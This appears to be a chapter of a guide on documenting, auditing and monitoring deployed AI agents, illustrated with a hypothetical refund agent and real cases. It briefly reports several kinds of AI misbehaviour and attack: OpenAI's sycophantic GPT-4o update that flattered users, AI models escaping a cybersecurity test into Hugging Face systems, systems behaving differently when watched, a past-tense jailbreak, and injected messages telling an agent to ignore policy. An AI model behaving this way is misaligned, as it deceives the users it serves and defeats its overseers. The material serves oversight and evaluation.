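The full template has thirteen categories, covering everything from the agent's permissions to known errors in the scoring. A field can contain a value, a reference to a document, "not assessed", or "withheld" with a reason. If a field were blank, a buyer couldn't tell whether the seller had overlooked the question or left out an unfavorable answer. With "not assessed", the buyer knows the seller didn't do the assessment and can follow up.

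Reviewers classify the evidence as supporting the claim, partially supporting it, not supporting it, contradicting it, or indeterminate. They also record the narrowest claim that the evidence does support. Palia and colleagues suggest a response to each kind of gap. For example, if nobody checked the outcome independently, the conclusion should cover only what the agent attempted. If the tests missed important groups of users, the company can narrow the intended use, add controls, gather more evidence, or postpone the decision.

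Every record ends with a summary in a fixed form, and the shop would run into trouble when it tried to write one. If it needs the claimed 95 percent before it lets the agent work alone, it doesn't have the evidence. Suppose the head of customer service decides that 90 percent will do as long as staff handle the disputed deliveries. The summary could then read:

> The test of 400 sampled requests supports the claim that the agent, as configured on December 15, decides at least 90 percent of refund requests correctly. It does not establish the seller's claim of 95 percent, or that the agent never pays the wrong account. The shop will let the agent decide routine requests alone and send those about disputed deliveries to staff. It will review this decision on March 31, or earlier if the configuration changes. The head of customer service lowered the standard from 95 percent after seeing the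 results and accepts the remaining uncertainty.

The last sentence is embarrassing because the shop should have set its pass mark beforehand. The record can't prevent a shop from lowering its standard later, but it shows the next manager who made the decision and why, so that they can question it.

The proposal's addition to model and system cards is this close connection between evidence and decision. Palia and colleagues have no evidence yet that it works, and they say it should remain a proposal until studies show, for instance, that it narrows claims or changes decisions. Filling in thirteen categories for every claim would overwhelm a small shop. Palia and colleagues recommend matching the detail to how severe, reversible and uncertain the consequences are. For the refund agent, the summary and a page of supporting detail would probably be enough.

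### Evaluation Cards

A buyer who wants to check a seller's statement about the underlying model has to search leaderboards, company blogs and research papers for test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers these results into one record. The software combines existing descriptions of benchmarks, logs of test runs and catalogues of models, so developers have hardly anything new to fill in. The researchers think the burden of new forms is one reason earlier documentation schemes did not catch on.

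The software traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. In one example, someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The number is actually the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, taken from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only "MATH" might have compared the score with one based on different questions.

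The cards also carry four signals: which settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how much of the expected documentation exists, whether the developer or an outsider reported each result, and whether two reports of the same test used different setups or got different scores. Readers can choose between a view for researchers and one for people who work on policy.

Evaluation Cards therefore make it much easier to see what a published result leaves out. The shop could use them to question a seller who quotes the model's benchmark scores. The cards cover models and public benchmarks, so they wouldn't include anything about the shop's own refunds.

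### NIST's documentation templates

NIST is working on common headings for this kind of document. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers one template for datasets and another for models. The model template's eight main fields are identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance.

The draft template requires a document only to identify the model and to put anything else it includes under the right headings. A developer could therefore leave out every limitation and still truthfully say that its document follows the template. The draft also has a more detailed default version with a field for limitations, which it recommends when the developer knows that people are likely to try uses the model is badly suited to. The field for out-of-scope uses is optional, and a document can omit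 either field and still conform.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the requirements light because the templates have to suit every kind of organization and model. Anyone can write a stricter version, called a profile, for a particular field. For example, hospitals could agree on a profile that requires developers to document limitations, and then refuse to buy any model whose documentation doesn't meet it.

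The narrow scope is harder for a buyer to work around. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out even the filters that developers commonly put on a model's output. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier stage of the same project, acknowledged substantial interest in documenting whole systems but said the practice had been studied too little to standardize. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the center, an American advocacy group, urged NIST to include guidance on whole systems. The 2026 draft still leaves this guidance to future work.

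NIST may be right that nobody yet knows how to standardize these records well. But many of the refund agent's failures will come from its return policy, permissions and payment controls, which the templates don't cover. The draft does add consistency. If every laboratory used the same headings, a seller could compare models more quickly, and software could search the documents. In the default version, each document has a version number separate from the model's, so a reader can tell when the developer has corrected the text without changing the model.

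NIST said it would consider comments received by September 16, 2026. As with its proposed testing standard, it plans to pass the finished version to an American standards committee, and use will be voluntary.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that decides whether to refund a customer for a pair of shoes is very probably not high-risk, but a company that sold a similar agent to a bank for assessing loan applications would have to comply.

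The provider of a high-risk AI system must produce technical documentation that lets national authorities and outside assessors check the system. The European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) requires this documentation to cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports.

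The seller also has to give instructions for use to the organizations that deploy the system. Article 15, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these to state the system's accuracy and how the seller measured it, so a bank should receive more than the figure "95% accurate". The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what else the instructions must cover. They must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy, and circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also explain how people are to oversee the system, how to maintain it and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

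The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the law covers so many techniques and uses that it is hard to write general criteria that are both useful and appropriate. A seller can therefore declare an accuracy figure, as the Act requires, and leave the bank to decide whether it is good enough.

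These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the loan assessor, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

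The same regulation lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It also adds a duty for the original seller of an AI system when another company turns that system into a high-risk one and so takes over legal responsibility for it. The seller must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" where this is relevant to compliance, and can be fined for failing to do so. Sellers are exempt if they have clearly specified that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one, and many will presumably say this in their terms.

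### Whether a warning protects the seller

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, limits how far warnings protect sellers from liability. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The recitals also say that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

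Most of the refund agent's mistakes would fall outside the directive, which compensates people for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, because a missing refund is a purely financial loss. It would be different if the agent told a customer to keep using a kettle with a damaged cord until the replacement arrived, and the customer got an electric shock. People who return faulty goods will foreseeably ask whether they can still use them, so a line in the instructions saying that the agent "may give incorrect safety advice" would be a weak defence. The seller would do better to stop the agent from giving such advice.

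A seller would be unwise to leave failures unrecorded for fear that a court will order it to hand over the evidence. If the seller doesn't disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the seller proves otherwise. The seller can sometimes argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available then, rather than what the seller knew.

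### What developers disclose

Public records of AI tests are mostly incomplete. Reuel and colleagues applied their software to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the expected documentation. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had reported 16.6 percent of the settings and the developers had reported none.

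For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually have no other result to check a score against. In about half of the groups where several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. These figures cover only the sources that the software draws on. A developer may have kept better records privately, or documented a setting in a long report that the software doesn't read.

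Two indexes that researchers compile by hand also show gaps in what AI developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on their disclosures. The 2025 average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so not all of the drop reflects a change in behaviour. The 2025 AI Agent Index is closer to the shop's situation because it covers agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, its compilers found no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders.

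Sellers may tell a paying customer more than they publish, but these results suggest that the shop will have to ask for this information, preferably before it signs the contract.

### Box-ticking, unread pages and attackers

Palia and colleagues warn that documentation can become "compliance theater", in which an organization rewards staff for completing the record and nobody asks whether the reasoning is sound. They propose that important entries link to evidence a reviewer can inspect, and that "insufficient evidence" remain an acceptable answer. They also want consequential decisions to expire when specified parts of the product or its environment change.

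Someone could satisfy all of these rules as a formality. The links help most to guard against this, because a buyer can pick an entry at random and ask to see the evidence behind it. If the seller of the refund agent can't produce a single transcript for its entry on disputed deliveries, the shop has reason to doubt the other entries too. A good record can't make up for a bad test, as Palia and colleagues stress, but it can make the mistake easier to find.

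Another complaint is that nobody reads these documents. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that long ones can overwhelm readers and are hard to keep current. They suggest separate versions for different audiences, which take more work to maintain. A little evidence suggests that documentation influences people's choices. In a 2024 study of model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads then rose moderately. That doesn't show that anyone read the limitations section, which was among those developers most often left empty.

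Where possible, the shop shouldn't rely on staff reading the record. Its chat window asks every customer whether the parcel arrived, which works even if no one on the chat desk has opened the record. The record is still needed to explain why the question is there, because otherwise someone tidying up the chat window later might remove it as a nuisance.

For some entries, the most serious objection is that records help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz list malicious use among the possible results of publishing documentation. Palia and colleagues propose publishing the methods, the versions tested and the nature of anything withheld, and showing the sensitive material only to authorized reviewers. The company should also explain why it withheld something and how that limits outside scrutiny.

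The shop can decide separately whether to share each entry about the refund agent. The entry on disputed deliveries is safe to share because it describes wrongful refusals, which a thief can't profit from. An entry that explained how to get a stranger's refund sent to a new card would show readers how to commit fraud. The shop should keep the exact messages that cause this failure private, tell its staff that the agent must never change the payee, and have the payment system enforce that rule. Keeping the whole failure secret would protect the shop less than it seems to, because a fraudster can find it by trying a few dozen messages, while the staff who could have stopped the payments would not know to look for it.

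## Monitoring the product after release

On January 4, the refund agent starts deciding live requests, and the shop can see what people write to a machine. Customers will also adapt to the agent's decisions. Someone who gets a refund ten seconds after mentioning a broken zip may well give the same reason next time. Mistakes too rare to appear among 400 test requests may turn up within days, because a busy shop gets far more requests than that. Other harm builds slowly. A customer might tolerate one wrongful refusal but shop elsewhere after the third, and nobody reading only one of those conversations would see why.

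### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. A good benchmark score doesn't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't think of every way a product might fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

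The report cites two studies of models with good benchmark scores. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In the other, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

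The medical study is the better argument for monitoring, because its evidence comes from real use. The errors in warm models emerged in an experiment, so a developer with broader tests could have found them before release. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for tests a company could have run earlier, because by the time the shop notices a wrongful refusal, a customer has already gone without the money.

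### NIST's six categories of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are for the refund agent.

| Category | Question | What the shop or seller could monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refund decisions that are correct |
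| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Waiting times, and how often the order database fails to respond |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Messages telling the agent to ignore the return policy |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether customers get the refunds that consumer law guarantees |
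| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who write poor English lose out at every shop that uses the agent |

The categories come from three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and from a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The categories are a useful list of the difficulties practitioners have, but they don't measure how common or serious those difficulties are. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected them.

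Participants complained that there are no trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when they found something odd. To detect a decline in performance, a company needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, and in live use those answers tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. The records may also be scattered, as with the refund agent, where the laboratory, the seller and the shop would each hold part of the evidence. Monitoring costs money and needs skilled staff. Companies also have little incentive to tell others about their incidents. Some AI systems may behave differently when they detect that someone is monitoring them.

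The workshops left basic questions open, such as who should monitor a system and how often. A team can settle these for itself by assigning someone to check the system on a set day each week.

The shop has less evidence to guide its choice of monitoring tool. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside the academic literature, including sellers' own claims. The shop can run a simple check by slipping a few decisions it knows are wrong into the material and seeing whether the tool or the staff catch them.

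### Auditing a random sample

The shop can audit a random sample of the agent's decisions to estimate how often it is wrong. Every Monday, a program draws 200 of the past week's decisions, including refusals, and staff work out the right answer to each before they see what the agent decided. Every decision had the same chance of being selected, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate for the whole week.

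Suppose 93 percent of the agent's live decisions are correct. (The figures in this example are invented.) The standard error, which is roughly how far a week's score will typically be from the true rate, is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. If the agent's accuracy then falls by four points, the shop will have trouble confirming it from one week's audit. Chance affects last week's score as well as this week's, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A four-point fall is only about one and a half times that, and the shop could easily see one when nothing had changed.

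Over four weeks, the shop audits 800 decisions, four times as many as in one week. This halves the standard error to about 0.9 points, which makes a four-point fall between consecutive four-week periods hard to attribute to chance. If one weekly audit is worrying and the shop can spare the staff, it can audit another 600 decisions from that week and get the same precision within days, instead of risking a month of bad decisions.

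Weekly checks also produce false alarms. If a steady agent has a one in forty chance of setting off the alarm in any week, the shop should expect about one false alarm a year. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats auditing live systems in general as this kind of statistical problem, in which auditors use noisy and incomplete evidence to judge whether a system has broken a stated limit.

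Auditors have to define that limit precisely. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool's scores were equally well calibrated across groups. They disagreed largely because they defined fairness differently, so more data alone would not have settled the dispute.

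The audit, like the random sample in the original test, will usually miss rare mistakes. To catch payments to the wrong account, the shop should instead have a program compare the payee with the buyer on every refund.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints are easy to collect, and a few similar ones can be enough for the shop to identify a cause. If ten customers write that the agent kept asking for an order number they had lost, the shop has most of what it needs to document a new failure scenario.

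Complaints can't show how often the agent fails, though. Forty complaints in a week might come from 5,000 requests or from 25,000. The shop can look up the number of requests, but dividing by it gives only the rate of complaints. Customers who receive money they aren't owed seldom complain, many who are wrongly refused give up, and some who are rightly refused complain at length. One participant in NIST's workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Complaints may therefore double because the agent has got worse, because January is busy, or because the complaint button is now bigger.

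An incident report describes a case in which a product caused harm or came close to it. It can show that a failure is possible, and investigators can often use it to trace the cause. But public collections of incidents are no better than complaints for estimating how often failures happen. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who said that incidents depend heavily on news coverage, and they cite research showing that each database has its own inclusion criteria. Incident reports also tend to miss harm that affects thousands of people slightly, since no single person may have anything worth reporting.

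### Staged releases, controlled comparisons and field studies

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a few users before everyone else, so that it can still change its plans if something goes wrong. The shop could let the agent decide 5 percent of requests in the first week, have staff check all of those decisions, and expand from there. The checks would give the shop an error rate for the customers included so far, but if those customers were volunteers, the rate might not hold for the rest.

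A staged release doesn't show whether the agent caused a change in the shop's results, because results can differ between December and January for other reasons. To find out, the shop needs a controlled comparison, often called an A/B test. During the same weeks, it randomly assigns some customers to the agent and others to staff, or some to the old version and others to the new one. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in results is probably due to the agent or the new version. But the comparison covers only the outcomes the shop measures while the test runs. If the shop measures only customer satisfaction, the test will favor an agent that pays everyone.

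In a field study, researchers observe people using the product in its normal setting. An observer at the chat desk might notice that staff approve the agent's proposals without opening the order, which would explain errors that the audit had only counted. Field studies are good at finding such causes and can follow harm that builds over months, but they usually cover too few people to estimate rates precisely. They can also be slow to start, and a participant in NIST's workshops described waiting months for approval.

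### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI A/B tested an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and users seemed to like the new version. The update turned out to be sycophantic: according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

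The update had done well in the company's automated evaluations too, including those of behaviour. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not call it sycophantic. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update.

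OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to please users will probably please them in the test as well.

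The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates first with volunteer users, and explain known limitations even when an update seemed minor.

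This account comes from OpenAI itself and gives no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. It does suggest that live monitoring worked much faster here than for Claude Code, whose faults took Anthropic weeks to trace. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group without seeing the problem. Going slowly would have revealed it only if somebody had read the conversations or measured something other than user approval.

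### What automated-driving records can't show

Companies often collect live data because a regulator requires it, but using the same data to compare products can be misleading. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, with examples from automated driving.

For years, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Miles per disengagement is not a reliable way to rank the companies, because they chose their own routes and conditions, and a cautious company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will look worse than a reckless one. The reports also left out simulations and some driving on private roads or in other states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports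 as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of crashes, which are closer to what the public cares about. But the reports don't include the number of miles driven, so a company with a thousand cars will tend to have more crashes on record than a company with ten. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and some companies are better than others at finding out about crashes.

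A study of Waymo's cars came closer to a fair comparison. It compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Including mileage was a great improvement because it allowed the study to calculate crash rates, but the result still depends on whether the benchmark matches the places and conditions in which Waymo drives. The most severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference could take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo was also involved in the analysis, which an outsider would have found hard to do without its mileage data. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

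Lin and colleagues present no new measurements, but their argument is persuasive because the agencies that publish the data acknowledge many of the same limits. The refund agent's buyer could make the same mistake with a seller's log of handovers to staff. Few handovers may mean that the agent is competent, or that it decides cases it should have passed on. If one seller reports 12 incidents and another reports 40, the shop needs to know how many requests each agent handled, what kind they were, and who was looking for incidents.

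### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, such as an agent that assesses loan applications for a bank, to monitor them after release. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. Some of the data may come from organizations that use the system. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission is due to publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, according to *Article 72 post market monitoring by providers*.

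Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the time limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

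Some harm that the law covers would never be noticed as an incident. If the loan agent discriminates against an ethnic group, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The bank or the provider would have to compare many decisions to discover the breach, so how well the duty to report works depends on the quality of the monitoring.

The EU's monitoring duties for high-risk systems will probably start in practice on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to those dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as applying to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while the duties to monitor and to report incidents are in Chapter IX. But those duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those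 postponed.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

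### Monitoring and privacy

To audit the refund agent, staff have to read customers' messages, which contain more than the agent needs to know. Someone returning a pregnancy test or a funeral suit, for example, may explain why. A company sees more of these personal details as it examines live use more closely, and Rao and colleagues found this conflict between monitoring and privacy in both the workshops and the papers. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a seller may have promised its business customers not to share anything. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of a conversation can identify the person.

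One solution is to look only at summaries. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, reports patterns across many conversations with its model Claude. Anthropic describes a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledges that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended. The shop might learn from a summary that many customers ask about missing parcels, but not whether the agent treated a particular customer correctly.

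The European Commission's *Recital 155* says that a provider's monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from police and other law-enforcement users. The developer of a facial recognition system may therefore learn least about the system's mistakes in criminal investigations, where they could get an innocent person arrested.

The shop can reduce the conflict by showing people only the data they need for their checks. Its auditors need the conversation, the order and the return policy, but not the customer's name or card number. The program that checks payees does need the account details, but it can be set to report only whether they match. The shop should tell customers that staff may read a sample of chats, and delete the auditors' copies once it has settled any disputes. If it deletes them too soon, it will have nothing to examine when a customer complains in March about a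 refund the agent refused in January.

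## Keeping tests representative as the product changes

The shop tested the refund agent in December, using requests from the previous winter. By the end of February, the result may no longer hold for the agent customers use.

### What can change

Changes to the product itself undermine earlier evidence the most. If the seller replaces the model, edits the instructions, adds a tool or alters the software that runs the model, the shop can no longer rely on its figures for accuracy and consistency. An automated grader's error rates may change too. The record of known failures also becomes doubtful, because an update may have fixed the agent's handling of disputed deliveries, in which case staff would be checking them unnecessarily. Controls outside the agent are unaffected, so a payment system that rejects payments to strangers will still reject them.

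When the users and their requests change, the overall score drops first. The agent may handle each type of request as well as before, but customers now send more of the difficult ones.

The circumstances behind the requests can also change. If the carrier stops photographing deliveries, the correct decision for the same message about a missing parcel may be different. The answer key would then be wrong, and so would any score based on it. If the return policy has changed since last year, an agent that still follows the old one would get full marks on a test that nobody had updated.

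Finally, the test's scores can become a poor guide to which version is better. The seller may have seen the cases, or the agent may have become so good at them that every new version passes.

These changes are easy to miss. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that a model's performance can decline when its inputs change, even though processor and memory use look normal. A fault can also start far from where it becomes visible. In their review of monitoring, Naveed and colleagues divide a live system into five layers: the preparation of data, the model's output, the agent's steps, the computers that run the system, and the application people use. None of the 94 sources they reviewed covered the whole system.

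### When the mix of requests changes

In the December test, the agent was right on 95 percent of routine cases and 75 percent of disputed deliveries, which made up a tenth of the requests. Suppose the shop had let the agent go on deciding disputed deliveries, and that in February the carrier's new drivers started leaving parcels at the wrong doors. Disputed deliveries rise to 30 percent of requests. (These figures are invented.) The shop can estimate the agent's new accuracy by multiplying the accuracy for each type of request by its share and adding the results:

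December: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%

February: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 75% = 89%

Accuracy falls by four points although nobody has changed the agent. This calculation, called reweighting, also works in the other direction. If a February audit finds 89 percent, the shop can apply December's shares to February's results for each type. If that gives 93 percent again, the changed mix of requests explains the fall, and the shop has no reason to blame the seller's latest update.

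Reweighting makes the estimate depend more on the disputed deliveries, and the shop tested only 40 of those. The true success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent. That uncertainty alone means February's accuracy could be from about 84 to 92 percent.

The method also assumes that the agent does as well on February's disputed deliveries as on December's. It may not, because a photograph of a parcel at a neighbour's door is harder to interpret than a missing photograph. And if customers start asking about something new, such as refunds to gift cards, the shop has no earlier result to reweight and needs new test cases.

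The shop also has to know what share of current requests each type makes up, so somebody has to sort a sample of live requests by type. Reweighting is therefore best for a quick estimate, which can show whether a new test is urgent. In practice the shop sends disputed deliveries to staff, so the same change would hardly affect the agent's accuracy but would roughly triple the number of disputes staff have to settle.

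### Comparing two versions on the same requests

Suppose the seller offers an update in February, and the shop tests the update on the same 400 requests it used in December. These results are invented too.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 352 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 12 | 16 |

The old version got 372 requests right and the new one 364, so the score fell from 93 to 91 percent. The shop has to work out whether the new version is worse or the drop is due to chance.

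Because both versions decided the same requests, the shop can use a paired test, known as McNemar's test. It leaves out the 368 requests on which the versions did equally well, since these don't show which is better. That leaves 32, of which 20 got worse and 12 got better. If the update made no overall difference, each of the 32 would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, is

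2 × [C(32, 20) + C(32, 21) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.2

An update that did no overall harm but changed 32 results would therefore produce a split this lopsided about one time in five, which is too often for the shop to conclude that the update is worse.

The results also don't show that the update is harmless. The 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy runs from about 4.8 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a serious decline is still possible. If four times as many requests gave the same proportions, with 80 worse and 48 better, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

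Before paying for a larger test, the shop should read the 20 new failures. If 15 of them involve customers with two orders, the update has probably broken something specific, whatever the overall result. If even one is a payment to a stranger, the shop can reject the update for that alone. It should also run the old version again, because some of the 32 results might have changed even without the update.

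The shop should decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. It could require the seller to show that an update is at most two points worse than the old version. This update would fail, because the interval includes much larger declines. A shop that accepts every update not proven to be worse would install it, and could then install several more that each lose a point or two.

### Three faults at Anthropic

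A product can get worse even when the model, its name and the customer's instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first, this affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

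On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which occasionally made the models produce very unlikely words or characters. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault also dates from late August, when Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed an old workaround it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. Once the workaround was gone, the system sometimes failed to consider the most probable word. Whether the bug appeared depended on factors such as which operations had run before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

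Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It said it would add more sensitive ones and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

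A test's overall score may not reveal a rare fault. A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests would reach only about three in a test of 400, and even if the agent failed all three, the score would drop by less than a point. It is better to test for the fault itself, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

Anthropic's tests also missed the Claude Code problems of spring 2026 at first, partly because staff were using a version with experimental features and partly because a display change hid one of the bugs in most sessions. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use exactly the version customers get.

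### Detecting changes behind an API

The refund agent's seller may not learn when its supplier changes the model behind an API. *Model Equality Testing*, a study by Gao and colleagues, compared the output of services offering Meta's Llama models with the output of the originals. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a third of the services differed. A service can differ for several legitimate reasons, so this doesn't mean a third were cheating.

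Some methods detect changes in a service by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) collects text from a model at two times and compares the distributions of linguistic features with a standard statistical test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities a service reports for each possible next word. They request a single token (a word or part of one) and track its average probability. This can detect a single step of additional training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but many services don't reveal these probabilities.

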